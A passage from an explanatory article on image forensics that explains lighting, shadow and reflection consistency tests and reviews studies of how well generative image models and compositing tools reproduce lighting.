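Uneven reflectance causes large errors. Suppose the point facing right in the first example belongs to a darker material that reflects half as much light, so its brightness is 68.3 instead of 136.6. The estimated direction of the lamp changes from 30° to 51°. The ambient light comes out at −67, which is physically impossible, so the analyst should notice that something is wrong. With more points and a smaller difference between materials, the error may not produce an impossible value. Riess and his colleagues added a factor for each material to correct for its reflectance,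 so analysts can use skin and clothing together.

Some shapes reveal little about the direction of light. All the normals on a vertical column are horizontal, so its shading can't show how high the lamp is. A flat wall has only one normal and reveals even less. According to Riess, the outline test works best with light from the side and is less accurate with light from the front, where a face model does better. Neither version models a lamp behind the subject, and in open shade the light may have no main direction. Several lamps are acceptable if the two people being compared receive the same mixture of light, but not if each stands nearer a different lamp.

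Cameras store brightness on a curved scale. In most image files, a pixel with the value 200 received about four and a half times as much light as a pixel with the value 100. The software has to undo this curve before fitting the equation, and it can do so only approximately if someone has adjusted the contrast.

### Using the whole surface

Matern and colleagues avoid tracing outlines by using the shading across the whole object. At each pixel, their program finds the direction in which brightness rises fastest, then averages these directions. On a sphere, the average points towards the light within the picture plane. Light from the camera's position makes brightness rise towards the centre from every side, so its contributions cancel. If all the light comes from there, the average is zero and the method gives no direction.

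The program discards the steepest changes in brightness, which usually come from printed patterns and the edges of objects, and gives the remaining pixels equal weight. On a sphere with varying surface colour, its estimates were within 1.5° of the true light direction.

A more realistic test used a computer model of a Buddha statue, with folds and hollows and the shadows they cast on it. With the light at 45°, 90° and 135°, the program estimated 55.2°, 90.3° and 128.6°. The largest error, 10.2°, is fairly small for such a complicated shape. But the rendering had only one light and left out light bouncing between surfaces, so errors in ordinary photos could well be larger.

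Matern and colleagues compare two objects with a trained classifier that uses the whole distribution of brightness changes as well as their average direction. They report that resizing and compression did not affect the method, a major advantage over detectors such as CAT-Net, which failed on pasted-back edits after one ordinary JPEG save.

### Garden spheres from DALL·E 2

Early image generators were obvious candidates for this kind of analysis because they don't calculate where light goes. Farid tested OpenAI's DALL·E 2 in 2022, using spheres because their normals follow directly from their outlines. He generated 50 images of a concrete sphere in a garden and used a similar web search to find 50 photographs, mostly from garden suppliers. He estimated the nine lighting coefficients for each sphere and divided them by the ambient term to remove differences in overall brightness.

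The typical lighting was similar in the generated images and the photographs. When Farid compared the median coefficients, the R² was 0.80, where 1 would mean that one group's medians perfectly predict the other's. The largest difference was in the 3z² − 1 pattern, which had a coefficient of 0.09 in the generated images and −0.13 in the photographs. The generated spheres tended to have light from both the front and the back, which was uncommon in the photographs. The lighting in the generated images also varied more from image to image.

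Farid then generated ten images of gardens with several grey spheres and compared five spheres in each, giving 100 pairs. If distant light falls on all the spheres in an image, their coefficients should match. The R² was 0.54 for the ambient term, 0.69 for the first-order terms and 0.65 for the second-order terms. He suggests that the spheres may have had different shades of grey, which would lower the agreement in the ambient term. Agreement was particularly poor for light from the front and back.

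These results gave analysts some reason for optimism at the time, but the lower scores don't prove that lighting was less consistent within an image than across images. The score of 0.80 compares medians over 50 images, which removes much of the noise, whereas the lower scores compare individual spheres. Farid also didn't measure groups of spheres in real gardens, where neighbouring spheres can shade one another and reflect light. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested only one model, which much better ones have since replaced.

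### Sixteen models and a grey sphere

*Shedding Light* provides the missing comparison with real light. Giroux and colleagues used a public collection of indoor scenes that each contained a grey matte ball and a chrome ball. A motor turned a flash to 25 positions in each scene, and the camera took a photo at each one. After removing unsuitable photos, they had 23,023 from 1,006 scenes. They worked out the true direction of light at each ball from the position of its highlight.

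They covered both balls with flat grey discs and asked 16 generative models to paint two matte grey spheres over them, with shading that matched the scene. A segmentation program located the new spheres, and a filter rejected any that were flat, noisy or misshapen. Another program then adjusted the light and material of a computer-rendered sphere until it matched the generated one, which gave the direction of the light. They didn't score the light's strength, because a pale ball in weak light can look the same as a dark ball in strong light.

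This table gives the median direction errors for eight of the models, ordered by release date.

| Model | Released | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 34.8° |
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | November 2024 | 11.4° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 28.2° |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 15.8° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 16.7° |
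| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 15.7° |

Newer models were not generally more accurate. FLUX.1 Fill had the lowest error of the 16 models, although it was more than a year older than the newest ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did significantly worse than its predecessors. Larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones. Google's Nano Banana 1 and 2 were the best closed models, but they were slightly less accurate than the best open ones. The type of tool made little difference, with a median model error of 17.4° for inpainting models and 15.7° for image editors.

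Giroux and colleagues also found no significant difference in the accuracy of the light when they varied the prompt for four of the models, from "two grey spheres" to detailed instructions about shading. A forger therefore can't necessarily correct the light's direction by asking for it in the prompt. The researchers suggest that models learn lighting as a by-product of learning to make convincing pictures.

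The direction of the real light mattered much more. The next table averages the median errors of 13 models, leaving out the three worst.

| Direction of the real light | Average median error |
|---|---|
| Front | 11.5° |
| Top | 11.9° |
| Right | 20.0° |
| Left | 22.7° |
| Top right | 22.7° |
| Top left | 22.9° |
| Top, from behind | 41.9° |

The models tended to move the light towards the front. Based on the median trend across all the models, when a generated sphere was lit from 30° to one side, the real light was typically about 54° to that side. The two most accurate models had a weaker bias in the same direction.

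Most models adjusted the light to the position of each sphere. Giroux and colleagues compared how much the direction of the light changed between the two real balls with how much it changed between the generated ones. The median discrepancy was 5° or less for 12 of the 16 models and below 14° for all 16. Copying the colours around each sphere would not produce this result. However, the light on two generated spheres can differ by the right amount and still be wrong on both. Two inserted objects may therefore agree with each other, so an analyst should include at least one object from the original photo in the comparison.

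### Errors in the colour of the light

Because the models had to paint grey spheres, the researchers could treat any tint as the colour of the light. They measured colour error on two scales, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow:

ΔE = √(Δa² + Δb²)

A difference of 1 is just visible when two colours are side by side. Differences become noticeable between 3 and 6, and above 6 the colours look distinctly different. All 16 models had median colour errors below 6. FLUX.1 Fill and Hunyuan 2.1 were below 3, and several others were close to 3. Models with a large direction error usually had a large colour error too, but there were exceptions. Z-Image Turbo, for example, was almost as good as FLUX.1 Fill at direction but considerably worse at colour.

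These errors are small compared with the uncertainty of the illuminant-colour tests. For a mid-grey sphere, a shift of 3 towards yellow corresponds to about 2.7° in the colour of the light, and a shift of 6 to about 5.4°. Riess and Angelopoulou's estimator had a median error of 4.4° even on photos with a single known light. An analyst using it would often be unable to tell a typical generated tint from measurement error.

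### How far the results extend

The sphere-fitting program itself makes errors, with a median of 2.55° on rendered spheres with known lighting. On the real balls, its estimates differed from those based on highlights by a median of 9.35°, which Giroux and colleagues consider an upper limit on the measurement error. The 11.4° error for FLUX.1 Fill isn't far above that limit, so part of it may come from the measurement. The much larger errors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Hunyuan 2.1 clearly reflect bad lighting. These two models also produced few usable spheres. Giroux and colleagues say this worsens their results, because the spheres that passed the filter tended to be worse than those of other models.

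A second method skips the fitting step and directly compares how brightness is spread over the real and generated spheres. It puts much the same models at the top, which supports the overall ranking.

All the scenes were indoors with one dominant light, and none had a light directly behind the ball, so the results don't show how well the models handle sunlight or a room with several lamps. A sphere is also an unusual thing to add to a photo. Training data contains far more people than grey balls, so models may shade people more accurately, but there are more ways to shade a face incorrectly.

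The newest model tested is Nano Banana 2, from February 2026. The test includes no OpenAI models, so it doesn't cover GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst or Flare. It also leaves out Google's Nano Banana Pro, which led the lamp-switching test by Küchler and colleagues. The lack of progress up to early 2026 is a reason not to assume that the untested models are better, but it isn't evidence that they are just as inaccurate.

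### Deciding about one photo

People are unlikely to notice most of these errors. Giroux and colleagues cite perception studies in which observers began to detect inconsistent light at about 30° on simple rendered shapes and at 30° to 40° in more realistic scenes. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a median error in that range. The thresholds are approximate because the studies used few scenes and tested directions at wide intervals, but they suggest that an edit can look natural while its light is 15° or 20° wrong, so measurement could find errors that a viewer would miss.

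The trouble is that measurements on ordinary objects have errors of a similar size. Suppose an analyst's estimate for each object has a random error with a standard deviation of 10°, which is optimistic for clothed people in a compressed photo. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 14°, even when the same light falls on both objects. To keep false alarms to 5%, the analyst has to ignore any difference smaller than about 28°. This is how often that rule would catch an inserted object:

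| Error in the inserted object's light | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 11° | 13% |
| 16° | 20% |
| 35° | 69% |
| 42° | 84% |

*Shedding Light* can detect much smaller errors in a model because it averages over hundreds or thousands of spheres whose true lighting is known, so random errors largely cancel. An analyst with a hundred edits from the same source might find a consistent bias of a few degrees, but with only one photo, each estimate keeps its full uncertainty.

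The table also assumes that the forensic method can measure the whole error, but the outline test can't. The errors in *Shedding Light* are angles in three dimensions, and one of the models' main faults is moving light from the side towards the camera. If the real light is 54° to the right and the generated light is 30° to the right, they differ by 24°. Both come from the right within the picture, so an outline test would find no difference. A face model could detect the change, but only if the edit adds a face and the original photo contains another to compare it with.

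The models do worst with light from above and behind, where their average error is about 42°. An error that large should be easy to detect, but the forensic methods also have difficulty with this lighting because neither the outline test nor the face model allows for a lamp behind the subject. Averaging brightness changes may work better. In Matern and colleagues' calculations for a sphere, the average still points in the right direction when the light is partly behind it. A good next step would be to test that method on generated objects lit from behind.

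For a single photo, a range of possible lamp positions is more useful than one estimated direction. In Carvalho, Farid and Kee's method, an analyst marks the three-dimensional shape of an object, and software estimates the direction of the light. The software then tests how much small disturbances change the estimate and calculates how probable each lamp position is. If the likely positions for two objects don't overlap, and the analyst can rule out a nearby lamp, the photo has probably been altered. The lighting error in generated content is typically about 16°, so the likely positions will often overlap and the test will be inconclusive.

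## Cast shadows and reflections

Shading often gives only a rough direction for the light, but the position of a shadow depends on geometry alone. An analyst who can match a point on a shadow to the point on the object that cast it can use a ruler to draw a line through both towards the light, whatever colour the surfaces are.

### Lines that meet at the light

The tip of a shadow, the point that cast it and the light source lie on one straight line in the scene. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight, so the three also line up in the photo. If a single light source lit the whole scene, the lines for all the shadows pass through its position in the image, which may be far outside the frame. This holds for the sun and for a desk lamp, and for shadows on a flat floor or a flight of stairs.

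Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, distinguishes three positions of the light. If the light is in front of the camera, lines drawn from each shadow through its object meet at the light, in the upper half of the image plane. If it is behind the camera, lines drawn from each object through its shadow meet in the lower half. On a sunny day, that meeting point is where the camera's own shadow falls. If the light is directly above or below the camera, the lines are parallel.

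Matching a point in a shadow to the point that cast it is easy for the corner of a box but hard for a bush or a round head. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) therefore replaces the line with a wedge. The analyst picks a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that enclose every part of the object that could have cast it. The light must lie inside this wedge, which continues beyond the frame. If the light is behind the camera, the wedge is rotated 180° around the shadow point.

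Their method also uses the shadow that an object casts on itself, such as the dark side of a fold in a shirt. The border between the bright and dark sides shows only which side the light is on, so it limits the light's position to half of the image plane.

### An example with three wedges

Suppose a photo shows three bushes in the sun. The analyst measures x to the right and y upwards, in hundreds of pixels. She picks one shadow point for each bush, at x = 0, 4 and 9 on the line y = 0. The wedges open upwards from these points.

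| Shadow | Left edge of wedge | Right edge of wedge | Range of x at y = 10 | Range of x at y = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 0.4y | x = 0.6y | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 |
| B | x = 4 | x = 4 + 0.2y | 4 to 6 | 4 to 8 |
| C | x = 9 + 0.1y | x = 9 + 0.3y | 10 to 12 | 11 to 15 |

Wedges A and B overlap in a region that contains the point (5, 10) and ends at (8, 20). None of it lies to the right of x = 8, and all of wedge C lies at x = 9 or further right, so no single light in front of the camera can explain all three shadows. A light behind the camera can't explain them either, because the flipped versions of A and B never overlap.

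With dozens of wedges, a computer has to do this check. Each edge is a linear inequality, which the software writes as

n·x − n·p ≥ −s, with s ≥ 0

Here x is the unknown position of the light, p is a point on the edge, and n is an arrow at right angles to the edge that points into the wedge. The slack, s, is the amount by which the light may violate the constraint. The software uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, to find the position with the smallest total slack. It does this once for the wedges as drawn and once for the flipped wedges. If either total is zero, one light could have cast all the shadows.

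For the three bushes, the smallest total is about 2 units, with the light at (12, 30). That point is on the edges of wedges A and C but 2 units to the right of wedge B, so the solution singles out B, even if C is the bush that someone inserted. Any two of these bushes could share a light, so the result proves that the three shadows are inconsistent with one another but doesn't identify the false one. Kee and colleagues' software searches for a small set of shadows that conflict with one another, and the analyst can then examine those objects for other signs of editing.

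If the wedges have no point in common, that is evidence of manipulation, provided that the scene had one light and the analyst drew the wedges correctly. A common point shows only that the shadows are possible. Kee and colleagues rotated an apple in a photo without changing its shadow, and the apple still passed because its wedge was wide. They also deliberately moved a toy robot's shadow along the rays from the lamp. This distorted the shadow but left every line pointing at the true light, so the test found nothing wrong.

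### How many shadows the test needs

A single wedge constraint provides little evidence. In Kee and colleagues' simulations, a randomly placed light satisfied one constraint 73% of the time, three constraints 25% of the time, eight 5% of the time and twenty only 1% of the time.

They then simulated just over a million composites of a rendered scene, in which one light fell on some of the seven objects and a different light on the rest. With 10 constraints, the two lights had to differ by 100° for the test to catch 80% of the fakes. With 20 constraints, a difference of 35° was enough, and with 50 it was 10°. The test passed every unaltered version of the scene. This doesn't give the false alarm rate for ordinary photos, which can have several lights, and whose shadows an analyst can misread.

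If editors misplace shadows by about as much as they misplace shading, typically around 16°, an analyst would need 20 to 50 constraints. Kee and colleagues say a typical picture easily supplies 50. A single added object may supply only a few, but these can be enough if the genuine shadows already confine the light to a small area, because even one narrow wedge from the added object can miss that area.

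Objects whose shadows fall outside the picture provide no wedge. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) extended the linear program to shading, so that the brightness of a surface also limits where a distant light can be. The test can therefore include a person cropped at the waist, though shading adds uncertainty.

### The same test for mirrors

A line from any point to its reflection in a flat mirror meets the mirror at a right angle. All such lines are therefore parallel in the scene, and in a photo they converge on one vanishing point, as railway tracks do. O'Brien and Farid turned this into a forensic test in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. The analyst draws lines through matching points on objects and their reflections, then checks whether the lines meet at a single point.

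The angle of the mirror determines where they should meet. If a line at right angles to the mirror has the direction (a, b, c), with c measured along the camera's line of sight, the vanishing point is at

(fa/c, fb/c)

from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. For an upright mirror turned 45° from facing a level camera, a equals c and b is zero. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the lines meet 1,000 pixels to the side of the centre. If a handbag's line misses that point by several hundred pixels while everything else in the mirror agrees, someone has probably moved or added the handbag or its reflection.

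Mirrors have an advantage over shadows because the number of lamps in the room doesn't matter. But few photos contain a mirror that shows enough recognisable points, and the formula doesn't work for curved surfaces such as car doors. Like the shadow test, the mirror test also misses a change in position along the line being checked, because a reflection can move along its own line without changing where the lines meet.

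### When genuine photos fail

Two lamps of similar strength give each object two shadows, and an analyst who mixes up the shadows will find a contradiction in a genuine photo. Kee and colleagues limit their method to scenes with one dominant light, such as sunlight or a flash. Several shadows behind one object usually show clearly that the method doesn't apply.

Large lights produce soft shadows with no definite tip. The width of the blurred border is roughly the width of the light times the distance from the object to the surface, divided by the distance from the light to the object. A window one metre wide and two metres from a chair therefore gives a blur half a metre wide on a wall one metre behind the chair. In sunlight, the blur would be only about a centimetre wide, because the sun appears so small in the sky. An analyst can draw wider wedges around a soft shadow, but these exclude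 fewer possible light positions.

Farid's *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* also describes two practical problems. Some lines are almost parallel, so a small error in a chosen point moves their intersection a long way, and lens distortion bends lines that should be straight. Wedges reduce the first problem, and software can often correct the second.

The analyst's judgement remains the weakest part of Kee and colleagues' method. Five people with some photo-editing experience learned it in an hour, and all five then analysed a test photo successfully, in half an hour on average. One of them included an invalid constraint and agreed afterwards that it was wrong. Other people can check for such mistakes by looking at the photo and judging whether a certain branch could have cast a certain shadow.

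### What survives in a generated edit

Neither test relies on a seam, sensor noise or compression history. A decoder that redraws every pixel may alter the texture of a pavement, but it will seldom move the tip of a shadow by more than a few pixels. Some editors also crop the image slightly, but this doesn't affect the tests because straight lines stay straight. If the model puts the shadow in the wrong place, the shadow test could therefore work on a regenerated edit, where detectors such as CAT-Net fail.

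Pasting back can cause further errors because, as with bounced light, a new object can't affect anything outside the mask. When the sun is 30° above the horizon, a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 3.1 metres long, which won't fit inside a mask drawn closely around the person. If a user masks a person to remove them, any shadow outside the mask stays.

Nobody appears to have run the wedge test on a large set of regenerated edits, so the evidence about how often it would succeed is indirect.

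### Early evidence from whole generated images

Farid applied the geometry to DALL·E 2 in 2022. He generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, and in every one the shadows were inconsistent with a single light. He also generated 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, and in 22 of them the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene. The shadows looked more convincing, since each one fitted its own cube fairly well and the error appeared only when he compared cubes.

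In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues looked for such errors automatically and on a much larger scale. They collected 400,000 indoor and 125,000 outdoor photos, captioned them by computer and had four generators make new pictures from the captions. They then trained an ordinary classifier to separate real from generated pictures by their pixels. The pictures it misclassified or was unsure about became the hard test sets.

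Three further classifiers worked without the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, which an existing detector had found. The second received the straight lines in the picture, and the third an estimate of its perspective. The researchers trained all three on pictures from the generator Kandinsky 3. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 72% to 97% across the main tests. On a mixture of indoor and outdoor pictures, the shadow classifier reached 80%, while the pixel classifier scored 49%, about the same as chance.

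The shadow classifier also worked on some generators it hadn't trained on. For indoor scenes based on recent photos, its AUC was 84% on PixArt-α and 70% on Stable Diffusion XL. All three classifiers did poorly on DeepFloyd IF. The shadow classifier flagged 65% of the undecided indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, while the line and perspective classifiers each flagged about 87%.

These results don't prove that the classifier found impossible shadows, because the outlines also show the number, size and arrangement of objects in a picture. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics, such as the number of object-shadow pairs or the length of lines, separated real from generated pictures with AUCs of 58% to 75%. Their classifiers did better, and in the examples they show, heat maps of what influenced the shadow classifier often highlight shadows that visibly point the wrong way.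 But a few chosen examples can't show how much of the classifier's score came from such shadows.

Most objects and shadows in an edited photo are real, so unusual numbers or arrangements of objects would help much less in detecting the edit. Sarkar and colleagues' classifier did flag a few published composites with misdirected shadows, but the test was too small to give a detection rate.

### How often current editors get it wrong

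Editing models have improved greatly since then, though less with shadows than with some other effects. The test set *PICABench* contains 900 edits that should have physical consequences, such as removing a lamp post whose shadow should disappear with it. People marked the regions where those consequences should appear. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions for each edit, and people reviewed them. GPT-5 then answered the questions by looking at the edited picture. An editing model's score is the percentage of these answers that match the correct ones.

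| Editor | Light and shadow | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 63.0% | 68.1% |
| Nano Banana | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.5% | 70.3% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| BAGEL | 47.0% | 49.4% |

General progress in image models hasn't fixed shadows. OpenAI's and Google's newer versions each improved by 4 to 6 points on reflections but by less than 2 on shadows. In the same test, Nano Banana Pro scored 11 points higher than its predecessor on the effects of adding or changing a light source.

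The scores show that visible faults are still common, but a score of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the edits have a wrong shadow. Several questions concern the same edit, an editor can earn points by producing the right appearance for the wrong reason, and the scores don't separate missing shadows from misplaced ones.

When the prompt described the expected result, BAGEL's score for light and shadow rose from 47% to 63%, FLUX.1 Kontext's from 55% to 62% and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 63% to 66%. A forger who knows where the shadow should fall can therefore ask for it. In the grey-sphere experiments, by contrast, describing the shading made no significant difference, perhaps because a shadow's position is easier to put into words than shading. The more detailed prompts also made the editors change more of the picture outside the requested edit, BAGEL most of all.

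Küchler and colleagues give a reason to doubt the ranking. GPT-Image-1.5 had the best overall score in *PICABench* but tied for last among six editors in their lamp-switching test, which compares the edit with a real photo. They also asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two pictures, one real and one edited, had more realistic lighting. When Flux 2 Max made the edit, GPT-5.5 chose the real photo only 28% of the time and Gemini 25%. An AI judge can evidently prefer lighting that is pleasing but wrong to lighting that is correct. The two benchmarks also set different tasks, so some disagreement is natural.

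In the lamp test, the editors differed most around mirrors. *Fill My Mirror* (2026), a paper on inpainting reflections, shows that generators can produce reflections that look plausible but face the wrong way or don't line up with the objects. The paper's method uses the scene's geometry to constrain the new pixels, so the mirror test may catch fewer edits as such tools spread.

*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most direct count of misplaced shadows. The researchers took real photos of objects, removed each object's shadow and prompted FLUX.1 Kontext to add one, but did not specify its direction. Three people judged the direction correct in 85.9% of the scenes. The model also corrected 83.2% of shadows that pointed the wrong way.

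So an older open editor with one of the lower scores in *PICABench* still gets the broad direction right about six times out of seven. Its errors are frequent enough to be useful to an analyst. But the object in these photos was real, and its shading could guide the editor, whereas a newly generated object has no real shading to follow. The judges also looked for the general direction, which is a much looser standard than lines that meet at a point. A shadow that is 15° off could satisfy them, and the wedge test might still catch it.

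The newest models with published *PICABench* scores are Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, both from late 2025. The scores don't cover GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst or Flare, which may place shadows better.

### Asking a model to find the error

Drawing wedges by hand takes too long for millions of pictures, but vision-language models, which answer questions about images, weren't reliable judges of shadows in one test. Morita and colleagues tested 21 such models on 458 scenes. They showed each model a correct composite beside one in which they had mirrored the object and its shadow but not the background, and asked which was physically correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 63.0% of the time, GPT-5 54.1%, and most open models about 50%, no better than guessing. People were right 90.9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

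The models were much better at noticing missing shadows, and the open models averaged 80%. An automatic check may therefore catch an edit with a missing shadow but pass one whose shadow points in the wrong direction.

The way researchers make a wrong shadow can also make it easier to detect. When Morita and colleagues rotated only the shadow, accuracy rose to 64.0%, because the rotated shape no longer fitted the object. Accuracy fell to 52.3% when they then had an editor redraw the shadow in a coherent shape and kept only results without visible flaws.

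Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, studied this problem systematically. They used the rendering program Mitsuba 3 to make 5,500 images from 500 scenes. Each scene has one correct version and ten versions with different violations:

| Type | Violations |
|---|---|
| Shadow | Wrong direction; missing cast shadow; missing contact shadow; shadow that disagrees with the object's shading |
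| Reflection | Missing reflection; wrong angle; wrong object in the reflection |
| Other | Floating object; misplaced highlight; impossible overlap between objects |

They retrained part of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on 300 of the scenes. The task was to name the violation, or report that there was none, and mark the affected region. One test used new scenes of the same kind. Another used shapes, materials and lighting that were not in the training scenes. A third used scenes that looked like the training scenes but had violations produced in a different way. For example, the researchers can make a wrong shadow by changing the lighting or by copying a shadow from another rendering, and they used only one of these methods for training.

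| Test | Category F1 | F1 for correct or violated |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the same kind | 64.0% | 94.8% |
| Unfamiliar appearance | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Violations made in a new way | 40.8% | 77.9% |

Category F1 is the average over the ten violations and the correct images. Three people scored 82.0% on a sample of the first test. The model's score fell twice as much when the researchers changed how they made the violations as when they changed how the scenes looked. The model had therefore learned, in part, to recognise traces of how the violations were made rather than the broken physical rule.

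Esfahani and colleagues warn that some of those traces may be halos. They composited several of the violations from separate renderings, and removing a contact shadow, the thin dark line where an object touches the ground, can leave a bright rim. In an earlier trial, the model correctly named 98% of the missing contact shadows but only 12% of the shadows with a wrong direction. The model could have reached 98% by recognizing where a contact shadow should be or by detecting the rim. Two of the shadow categories are deliberately similar, which may partly explain the 12%.

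A model that has learned to find compositing halos could score well on composites and still fail on a regenerated edit, which has a misplaced shadow but no pasted edge. High scores on rendered or composited violations are therefore weak evidence that a detector works on generated edits until it has also passed a test on edits from real tools. LLaVA answered only 38.6% of the *PICABench* questions correctly after training on the renderings, and 49.1% after further training on edited pictures.

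Even on familiar kinds of scenes, the retrained LLaVA also falsely reported violations in about 14% of the correct images. Esfahani and colleagues recommend such models for checking editing software and datasets, and say that a high score doesn't prove forgery.

It may be safer to automate the steps separately. Software like the detector that Sarkar and colleagues used can already pair objects with their shadows. It could draw a wide wedge for each pair, and the linear program could check whether the wedges share a point. A person would then need to review only the conflicting wedges. None of these studies tested this approach, which would still need a reliable way to recognise scenes with several lights.

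In another approach, Morita and colleagues had FLUX.1 Kontext draw the shadow that the scene implied, then asked each vision-language model which of the two candidates matched it. Average accuracy for the open models rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best reached 89.6%. This worked because the wrong shadows came from mirroring rather than from a generator. If a similar editor had made the suspicious shadow, FLUX.1 Kontext might repeat the mistake in its reference shadow, and the two would match.

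## Composites finished with generative tools

A compositor can cut a real actor out of one shot, place them in another, and use one model to clean the edge, a second to relight the face and a third to draw the shadow. The result is still a splice, but the models have repaired some of the marks of the join, with each kind of tool repairing different ones.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it reduces | What it can leave |
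|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned keying | A green-screen frame and a rough mask | A matte and the foreground's own colour | Halos | Wrong lighting, missing shadows, differences in noise and compression |
| Colour harmonisation | A composite and a mask of the insert | The same composite with the insert recoloured | Mismatched tint and brightness | Light from the wrong direction, missing shadows |
| Relighting | A cut-out subject and a background, or a description of one | The subject redrawn with new shading | Mismatched colour and direction of light | Errors in the new light |
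| Shadow generation | A composite with no shadow under the insert, and masks of the insert and of existing shadows | The composite with a shadow added | Missing shadows | Shadows with the wrong shape, position or strength |

### Learned keying

Because even a perfect matte can leave a halo, the method in *Foreground color prediction through inverse compositing* (2021) estimates the foreground colour as well. If that estimate is wrong by ΔF, the new composite is wrong by

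ΔC = αΔF

For the half-covered skin pixel in the earlier example, an estimate that is 20 levels too green makes the composite 10 levels too green.

Early networks for this task did badly near the subject's boundary, where accuracy matters most. *F, B, Alpha Matting* (2020) describes one whose colours were poor there and "radically incorrect" just outside it, so colours from the original image bled into new composites. The paper attributes this to training that penalised colour errors only where α was above zero. Its own network was trained on images with a known foreground colour at every pixel.

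*CorridorKey*, a free program from the video studio Corridor Digital, applies the idea to green screens. According to Digital Production's *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026), the program began as a way to save artists from cleaning up keys frame by frame on a show with many green-screen shots. It was trained on computer graphics, for which a renderer can supply the exact matte and colour. The software company Beeble has since added the model to its own tools.

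The documentation says the program reconstructs the subject as if the screen had never been there, but gives no error figures. It also says the model is better at filling in detail missing from a rough mask than at removing unwanted areas from one that is too wide. The program includes an ordinary spill filter as well. Unmixing the edge colours doesn't remove green light from solid skin or cloth. Criddle and colleagues note that research on learned mattes has mostly ignored spill, and that these mattes often need adjusting frame by frame.

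A learned keyer doesn't change the new background, so the background's noise and compression history can still differ from the actor's. CorridorKey may also add a resizing trace, because it predicts at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and has to rescale the result for a 4K frame.

### Colour harmonisation

A harmonisation network changes the insert's colours to suit the background, much as an artist does when matching two layers. This can hide a difference in the colour of the light, but it does little about the light's direction. Suppose the network simply multiplies the subject's brightness by k. The shading equation for one distant lamp becomes

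kI = (kL)·N + kA

The arrow L changes length but not direction, so a shading test gives the same direction before and after the correction. A network that corrects different parts of the subject by different amounts could change the estimate.

Tahir and Bal (2024), in *Deep Image Composition Meets Image Forgery*, tested how much a learned matte and harmonisation together help to hide a splice. From a public collection of roughly pasted objects, they kept the composites in which people had judged the object's position sensible. They rebuilt each one with a learned matte and a harmonisation network, which gave 24,964 pictures. They then tested a detector called Early Fusion on both the rough and rebuilt versions.

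| Version | Caught at original size | Caught after resizing to 512 by 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough composite | 87.7% | 78.4% |
| Learned matte and harmonisation | 86.9% | 71.9% |

At the original size, the better edges and colours made almost no difference, but after resizing, the refined versions were 6.5 points harder to catch. Tahir and Bal suspect that the detector was using compression and noise, which resizing damages, so the quality of the join then mattered more. All the test pictures were composites, so the figures don't show how many genuine photos the detector would flag. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the matte from that of the colours.

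### Relighting

Relighting tools redraw the subject with new shading, so they can in principle correct the direction of the light. In *LOCO*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight generative compositing tools do this. They photographed 62 objects in 49 indoor scenes, often moving the same object between spots with different light. The resulting 760 real photographs show what a correct composite should look like. Each tool received the empty background, the place to put the object and a photo of the object under other lighting.

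A neural network then estimated the direction of the light in each result and in the matching photograph. The researchers also compared the average colour inside a box around the object, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the errors for six of the tools:

| Tool | Direction of light | Hue | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyDoor | 34.3° | 37.0° | 0.177 |
| OmniPaint | 30.3° | 14.5° | 0.150 |
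| UniCombine | 26.6° | 13.1° | 0.103 |
| Insert Anything | 26.4° | 14.3° | 0.107 |
| DreamFuse | 26.2° | 10.2° | 0.099 |
| LOCO | 23.0° | 8.0° | 0.061 |

The researchers trained their own tool, LOCO, on ordinary videos with added virtual spotlights, which showed the same object under many kinds of local light. Compared with the best of the older tools, LOCO reduced the brightness error by 38% but the direction error by only 12%. Colour and brightness are evidently easier to correct than the direction of the light. Insert Anything often keeps the object's original shading and mainly makes the whole object lighter or darker, so the composite can still show lighting from the object's original photo.

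Part of the direction error may come from the network that estimated the light, and the scenes were all indoors. But even if the whole 23° error is real, an analyst with a single photo would often miss it. Under the 28° rule from the shading section, the test would catch a 23° error about 37% of the time and AnyDoor's 34° error about 68% of the time.

### Shadow generation

An object pasted into an image has no shadow there until someone adds one. *VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) presents a model that adds the shadow in two stages. The first stage predicts roughly where the shadow should fall. In the second, a diffusion model draws it, guided by estimates of the scene's lighting and depth.

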